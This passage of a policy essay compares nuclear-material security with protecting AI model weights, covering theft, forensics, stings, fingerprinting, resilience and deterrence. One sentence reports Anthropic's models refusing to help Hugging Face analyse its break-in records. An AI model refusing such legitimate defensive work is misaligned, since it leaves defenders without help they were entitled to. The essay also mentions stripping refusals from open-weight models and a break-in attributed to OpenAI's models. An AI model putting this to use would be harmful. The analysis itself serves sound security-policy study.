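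The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues also conflicts with their own plan for mutual sabotage. If the United States taught China to keep terrorists out of its data centres, the same defences might keep out American saboteurs. The conflict is smaller for simple measures such as tracking chip sales, which do little to protect a data centre from hackers.

### What Chinese and American experts propose

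Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan, one of the American participants, suggests three joint measures that do not require either country to inspect the other. The two governments could agree on common limits on the help models give users with computer attacks and chemical or biological weapons, so that a group refused by an American model could not get that help from a Chinese one. They could exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models. They could also set up an emergency line in case a terrorist group attacked one country and made the attack look like the work of the other.

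Michael O'Hanlon, also on the American side, supports these ideas but doubts that they are enough. He thinks AI is harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make arms control easier. He believes these measures will work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against one another. He even suggests that China and Taiwan need to reach a political settlement.

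The Chinese participants agree about the danger but object to broad controls on technology. Qi Haotian wants the two countries to build trust through small, specific projects first, such as safeguards on how AI models answer chemical and biological questions. He warns that rules focused on restriction could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng argues that nuclear controls do not transfer to AI, because advanced models and computing power are already spread across civilian industry. He wants the two governments to agree on a few uses to forbid and then take that list to the United Nations, since criminals will otherwise turn to whichever country has the weakest rules.

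Both sides can therefore support stopping terrorists from using a model. They disagree about guarding, which means keeping models and chips from spreading. Chan's common limits would also do little about open-weight models, because users can download the models and remove the refusals.

The governments have since adopted something like the emergency line. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping also told Donald Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed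 to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

An emergency line is a sensible place to start because it is cheap and exposes no secrets, but it does not protect any chips or files. It would help against theft only if governments agreed on what to report, and even then a government might hesitate to tell its main rival that a dangerous model had gone missing.

### Helping developers at home

A government has a much better chance of helping the AI companies in its own country, because it can share secrets with them more safely than with a rival and can pass laws they must obey. The leading companies are also rich, so they mainly need things that money cannot easily buy.

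Intelligence is the clearest example. A company sees the attacks on its own network, but a spy agency may know who is planning the next one and which tools they have. The September 2026 warning about distillation was this kind of help. Agencies can also check job applicants against records that an employer cannot see, and their hackers can test a company's defences by attacking them as a foreign service would. RAND thinks no company can reach SL5 without such assistance.

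The old disputes could return in a milder form. A company may worry that an agency will keep a flaw secret to use it for spying, or pass what it learns to a regulator. If a government tester accidentally shuts down a service, somebody has to compensate the customers. The industry recruits all over the world, so strict vetting could exclude some of the best researchers as well as the occasional spy. Such vetting makes most sense for the few people with direct access to the weights.

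US federal policy has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to work with developers against hackers and disloyal employees, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with the companies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes a little further. It requires large frontier developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them decide the level of protection.

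Britain has also preferred voluntary measures. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' consent, and the government's 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI is not binding.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on. An accompanying voluntary code of practice explains what this involves. Signatories should plan for insiders and for outside attackers who do not work for a state, roughly the thieves SL3 is meant to stop. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

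A company that spends heavily on security, or slows its research to protect its weights, may fall behind a careless competitor. Advice doesn't solve this problem, but a binding standard does, because every developer has to meet it. The standard has to specify attackers that testers can imitate, because otherwise companies and regulators can argue indefinitely about what counts as "adequate" security.

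### Who should pay

Left alone, a developer will probably spend too little, because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Suppose that losing a model would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $2 billion, and that a security measure costing $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points. These numbers are invented. The measure saves the company an average of

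0.05 × $200 million = $10 million a year

so it would lose money by adopting it. It saves other people another $100 million a year, which makes it well worth having. A government could close this gap by paying for the measure, by requiring it, or by making the company liable for the damage.

Requiring protection up to SL3 seems fairest. Leading developers can afford it, and the people who profit from a dangerous product should pay to secure it. Russia in 1992 was different because it had no money, and without American aid there was often no security at all.

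Making a company pay for protection against foreign governments is harder to justify. Under American rules, the operator of a nuclear power plant must pay for guards who can defeat the attackers in its design basis threat, but it doesn't have to defend the plant against an enemy state. An AI developer could likewise pay for security against criminals and terrorists, while the government contributed intelligence, vetting and expert testing against state hackers. If the government also wanted a company to isolate its best model at great expense for national security, that would be a good reason for it to pay part of the cost.

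Public money could also go further at a university or a small company than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Few such organisations can train a frontier model today, but the cost of any given capability is falling, so developers with no serious security team will be able to train models with dangerous skills. Paying for their cameras and software would repeat the upkeep problem the Americans had in Russia. It might be better to give them space in a well-guarded public data centre, where the government would maintain the protection and they could keep control of their models.

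## Acting after a theft or a leak

Even careful owners will sometimes lose what they guard. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes finding and recapturing lost nuclear material as the "second line of defense", after denying access. Customs officers look for the material at borders, police pose as buyers, and laboratories work out which plant made it. These methods are less reliable than a locked vault, but they can end the danger, because the thief no longer has the material once police recover it.

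### Uranium at the border

In the summer of 2002 a team from ABC News put a 6.8-kilogram cylinder of depleted uranium, a by-product of enrichment, inside a lead-lined steel pipe. They carried it by train from Vienna to Istanbul in a suitcase and shipped it to New York in a cargo container. American customs officers picked out the container for extra screening, found nothing and let it through. A year later the team shipped uranium from Jakarta to California, and customs officers again screened the container and found nothing.

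The cylinder was harmless, but *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling*, a 2008 Scientific American article by two scientists involved in the tests, argues that the same amount of HEU would also have got through. Much of HEU's radiation is low-energy gamma rays, which a thin layer of lead absorbs. The scientists calculated that two metres away, HEU behind one millimetre of lead may add less than 5 percent to the natural background radiation. The middle of a shipping container is further than that from the detectors on either side.

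The background radiation also varies with the cargo, because bananas, cat litter and concrete are all slightly radioactive. A detector that reacted to a 5 percent rise would flag many harmless containers. The detectors in use at the time already gave several hundred false alarms a day at some sites, and officers had to scan those containers again or open them.

The Department of Homeland Security insisted that it would have caught real HEU. The scientists had no HEU to smuggle, so their answer relies on calculation. Some HEU is easier to detect because it contains traces of another isotope, uranium-232, but the scientists estimated that about half of Russia's stock may contain too little of it to help much.

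Imperfect detectors can still be useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) argued that steady improvements in detectors would make terrorists less certain of getting through, which might discourage some of them. But smugglers can avoid border posts. Bunn compares stopping nuclear material at the American border to defending one's own goal line in football, except that this line is thousands of kilometres long and much of it is unguarded wilderness.

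### Buyers who work for the police

A thief who wants money has to find a buyer, and the buyer may be working for the police. In June 2011, a Moldovan lawyer named Teodor Chetrus went to a bank in Chisinau to confirm that a customer had deposited more than $330,000 as a first payment for HEU. He then brought the customer a sample in a lead-lined cylinder. The customer was cooperating with the police, who arrested Chetrus outside the bank, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom.

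The police used hand-held radiation detectors supplied by the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to its *HEU Seizure Highlights Moldova's Strong Work in Nuclear Security*. Detectors work much better when officers already know which bag to check.

Georgia formed a special nuclear police unit in 2005 with American help. The Moscow Times' *Georgia Details Nuke Investigations* reports that the unit ran 15 investigations, which led to dozens of arrests. Some of this work was not very professional. Bronner's *100 Grams (and Counting...)* describes a 2006 sting in which the smuggler carried weapons-grade uranium in plastic bags in his pocket, and the investigators forgot to bring cash and nearly lost him.

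The police have recovered very little material this way. The Center for Public Integrity published a list of seizures compiled by Lyudmila Zaitseva of the University of Salzburg. The six seizures on it from 1999 to 2011 that the IAEA had confirmed total about 280 grams, around 1 percent of what could be enough for a bomb. According to Physics Today, the last seizure of kilograms of material was in 1994.

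Perhaps there was little left to sell, or perhaps the police mostly saw samples. In Moldova they seized 4 grams of uranium, although an investigator said the sellers had promised 10 kilograms. Three months later, Moldovan officials said the criminals still had a kilogram, probably in another country (The Moscow Times' *Officials Say Crime Ring Has Uranium* (2011)). The alleged ringleader, a former Russian colonel, had escaped.

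Stings may help more by scaring buyers and sellers than by recovering a few grams of material. A genuine seller and buyer each have to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent, and Bunn considers this a major barrier to any sale. He recommended more stings, with the police posing as sellers as well as buyers, and rewards for anyone who reports an offer.

### Tracing uranium to its source

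Nuclear forensics can also show where seized material came from. A laboratory measures the proportions of isotopes and looks for impurities, both of which depend on how a plant made the uranium. It can also estimate how long ago a plant last purified the uranium. Purification removes the elements that uranium slowly decays into, so the laboratory measures how much of them has built up since.

American scientists compared the Moldovan sample with two others. A Bulgarian border guard had found one in a car in 1999, and French police had seized the other in Paris in 2001. The Bulgarian and French samples were enriched to about 72.6 percent, and all three came in similar lead containers. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, dated the Bulgarian uranium to within a month of 30 October 1993. American officials concluded that all three came from Mayak, a closed nuclear complex in the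 Urals.

The Center for Public Integrity found that American intelligence officials had come to believe that thieves had taken a whole bomb's worth of HEU from Russia in the 1990s and were still looking for a buyer. The matching uranium is good evidence of a common source, but it doesn't show that a large stockpile is missing. The glass ampoules resembled those in which Russian plants kept small samples from each production run. Bunn told the Center for Public Integrity that one could imagine a thief sweeping hundreds of such samples into a suitcase, and a thief who had only samples would have every reason to claim that he had more.

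Russia could have helped settle the question by checking its records, but it did not give the Americans the information they asked for. The Americans had paid a Russian institute $50,000 to analyse some of the Bulgarian uranium. The institute confirmed the measurements but said any nuclear state with the right facilities could have made the material. An executive of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, dismissed the idea of a missing stockpile as "a question out of spy plots".

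Global Security Review suggests that forensics could at best force a negligent state to admit that poor security had allowed a theft. Russia made no such admission, despite three matching samples, and nobody punished it. Governments would press much harder after an explosion. But *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* says it is uncertain whether the risk of being traced would deter a state from supplying material, and recommends keeping any threat of retaliation ambiguous.

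The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) points out that forensics can also help investigators look for more of the same material and help prevent a war against the wrong country. It adds that police work and intelligence may matter as much or more in finding the culprit. Lieber and Press similarly argue that investigators would not depend on laboratories alone.

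### What copying does to the odds

Bunn's model gives a rough idea of how much worse a theft is when the thief can copy what he has stolen. It assumes six attempts per decade to get the material for a bomb, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8^6 = 0.74

or 74 percent. With uranium, each success arms one group once. That group has a 28 percent chance of building a working bomb and using it, so the risk of an attack over the decade is only 29 percent.

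Now suppose that the thief steals a dangerous AI model and the copies reach twenty groups, each with the same 28 percent chance of carrying out an attack. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.72^20, or about 0.14 percent, so nearly every successful theft leads to an attack. The risk over the decade becomes

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.9986)^6 = 0.74

which is almost exactly the chance that anyone succeeds in stealing the model at all.

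This calculation is only an illustration, because the twenty groups are invented and Bunn's 28 percent describes nuclear bombs. Nobody has a comparable figure for attacks that use AI. The calculation assumes that the groups succeed or fail independently and that every thief shares the model. If only half of thieves shared it, the risk would be about 56 percent. It also assumes that the groups can't get an equally capable model another way, such as by using one that someone has published.

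| Change | Uranium, one group armed per theft | Copied weights, twenty groups armed per theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 74% |
| Attempts at theft are half as likely to succeed | 16% | 47% |
| Each group is half as likely to carry out an attack | 16% | 72% |
| Copies reach two groups instead of twenty | – | 46% |
| A shared defence has an even chance of stopping every group that one theft arms | 16% | 47% |

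Better security is more valuable for weights than for uranium because weights can be copied, but it is also less adequate by itself. Halving the success rate of theft lowers the risk by 27 percentage points for weights and by only 13 for uranium, because each theft of weights it prevents would have armed twenty groups. The remaining risk is still much higher for weights. To bring it down to 29 percent, guards would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt from 20 percent to less than 6.

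In the third row, making attacks a little harder after the model has spread does not help much. With twenty groups trying, at least one will probably succeed even if each group's chance of success is halved. Keeping most groups from trying would help far more, as would a defence that works against all of them at once, such as a software fix for the flaw they all planned to use.

### Could a stolen model be traced, disabled or starved of chips?

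Investigators might be able to tell which developer a stolen model came from. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions a kind of fingerprint that could help trace a model and is harder to remove than ordinary safeguards. The developer looks for unusual inputs that draw a characteristic answer from its own model and from modified versions of it, but not from unrelated models. Investigators can then try these inputs on a model they suspect was stolen. The number computed from a file can't identify modified versions in this way, because it changes whenever anyone alters the weights.

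A developer could go further by making slightly different versions for different data centres, so that a leaked copy would show which centre it came from and help the developer find the weakness in its security. But investigators need access to the stolen model to test it, and a careful group would keep it on its own machines. Like the analysis of the Moldovan uranium, a fingerprint can show where stolen material came from but not who else has it.

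A July break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, suggests how hard it may be to identify a model from an attack alone. Hugging Face reportedly waited ten days to learn that OpenAI's models were responsible (James, 2026). OpenAI could at least recognise its own models' activity, but if a criminal gang had run a stolen copy on its own computers, no developer would have had records of what the model was doing.

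Disabling a stolen model is harder still. A thief can avoid a permission check in the developer's software by running the weights with other software. The developer can encrypt the weights before a theft so that the file is useless without a key, but this doesn't help if the thief also takes the key or copies the weights while a machine is using them.

Governments could try to keep the thief from getting chips. Cloud companies could refuse suspicious customers, and police could seize machines. This would limit how many copies of the model a group could run at once, but a group that only wants advice from it may need no more than eight GPUs.

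If the thief publishes the weights, no one can recover every copy. A court can order a website to delete the file, but anyone who still has a copy can upload it again.

### Preparing before the capability spreads

Because a leak is so hard to reverse, several writers want society to prepare for dangerous people getting the model. Toner calls the time available for this the "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments can see from the leading models what attackers will soon be able to do and strengthen the likely targets.

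Her suggestions for defending against cyberattacks include training the people who run power grids and water systems, putting the best available models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Much of this would be worth doing even if no developer's weights were ever stolen or leaked.

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish such measures from attempts to control which AI models exist and who has them. They sort the measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely to begin, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage if it does. Suppose a group wants to use AI to shut down a power company. Better detection of intruders and a credible threat of prison might discourage it. If the group tries anyway, an early warning from another company might help the engineers block the attack. If the attack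 succeeds, the company could use spare equipment and a rehearsed repair plan to restore the electricity in hours instead of weeks.

They argue that society will need these measures more as training becomes cheaper and controls on models become less practical. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, leaving a country that had neglected its other defences badly exposed. Resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, spreads protection across many organisations.

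Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the history of computer security. For years, programmers have had free automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a routine part of testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were less smooth. When internet attacks were new, teenagers could bring down major shopping websites.

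This precedent is encouraging, but today's AI models may be harder to defend against. The older tools mostly found places where a program might fail, and turning a failure into a break-in still took skill. A model that can do both lets people without that skill break in. Defenders with early access to the same model can still find and fix many flaws first, as Mozilla did with Mythos, but each fix protects only the computers whose owners install it. An attacker who fails against a bank can try a small hospital, much as a uranium thief would look for the least protected reactor.

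Kapoor and Narayanan want professional security testing to reach such places, including schools, power grids and small government agencies. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual. Banks already use similar systems to catch fraud. These systems can raise false alarms, the same problem customs officers had with bananas and cat litter. If a system monitors a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, its operators get a thousand false alarms a day. A bank can afford staff to check them, but a village water company may switch the system off.

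The safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. According to James, Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the records of its break-in, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. The refusal was probably meant to stop hackers, whose questions can look much like those of their victims. Developers could reduce this problem by approving security teams before an emergency.

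Resilience has been neglected partly because it needs money and cooperation from many people. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, while better protection for thousands of hospitals takes legislation, budgets and years of routine administration. They think this makes restrictions tempting even when resilience would achieve more.

### Defences that take longer than the buffer

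Biology is the hardest case for this approach, because vaccines take so long to develop. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first widely tested vaccine that December. Those 11 or so months were extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only four months. Factories then needed many more months to make enough doses. Nobody would know which virus to prepare for until an attack happened.

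Toner's biosecurity suggestions therefore focus on measures that work against many pathogens, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for outbreaks, factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, and research into drugs that work against whole families of viruses. A government could buy masks within a few months if manufacturers had them to sell, but it could not count on inventing a universal flu vaccine in that time.

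She answers in part that preparation can begin before a dangerous model exists. She wants developers to get better at forecasting, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025 she judged that there was already clear enough warning of models that could help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for those models had begun. A government that acted on the warning would have had longer to prepare than the four-month gap between closed and open models.

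Toner accepts that this may not be enough. Several dangers could arrive together, or the changes could be too difficult. Someone might also discover a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She still thinks using the available time well is a better plan than trying to keep a capability secret forever.

Biological defences take a long time to build, which is also a strong reason to guard the weights in the meantime. Four extra months could be enough to finish a stockpile or a factory already under way, though not to develop a new vaccine from scratch. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as information. Governments can make some of those harder to get without waiting for a vaccine, for instance by screening DNA orders.

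### Arrest and deterrence after a leak

Guarding uranium seemed preferable to deterring terrorists because the uranium's owners knew where it was, while the terrorists were hard to find. Once a model has leaked, that advantage is gone, because copies could be anywhere. Security at the developer can prevent another theft, but it can't stop people who already have copies from using them in an attack. Governments then have to find and arrest those people, or persuade them not to attack.

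Deterrence may be less hopeless here than it was against al-Qaida. Many of the people a leak reaches would previously have been too poor or unskilled to plan a major attack, and they may be less committed than those who tried to buy uranium. The National Academies expect the near-certainty of being identified and punished to deter some groups, but not those that welcome retaliation because they hope for a wider war or the end of the world. If threats and arrests removed eighteen of the twenty groups in the example above, the risk over the decade would fall from 74 to 46 percent. Halving the success rate of theft would reduce the risk by about as much, but governments could still use threats and arrests after a theft.

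But they would have to be very thorough. Stopping ten of the twenty groups would lower the risk only from 74 to 72 percent, because the other ten would still be likely to include one that succeeded. An intelligence service that is already short of people may not be able to stop many more than ten, so the best time to make arrests is before the model reaches all twenty.

A criminal who steals a model to sell it may give the police that chance, because he has a reason not to publish it. Nobody will pay for a file they can download for free. For a while there may be only a few copies, and he has to offer them to strangers, any of whom could be an undercover officer. A sting at that stage could prevent most of the harm. It would be harder to arrange than the one in Chisinau because the two sides can trade online without meeting. The police also could never be sure that the seller had not hidden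 another copy. Someone who leaks a model out of conviction may publish it at once, leaving no time for a sting.

A developer should report a suspected theft immediately, even before it knows how much the thief took, because police can act only if they hear about the theft and defenders can use the adaptation buffer only if they know it has shrunk. Waiting ten days, as OpenAI reportedly did before telling Hugging Face about the break-in, would use up a twelfth of a four-month buffer.
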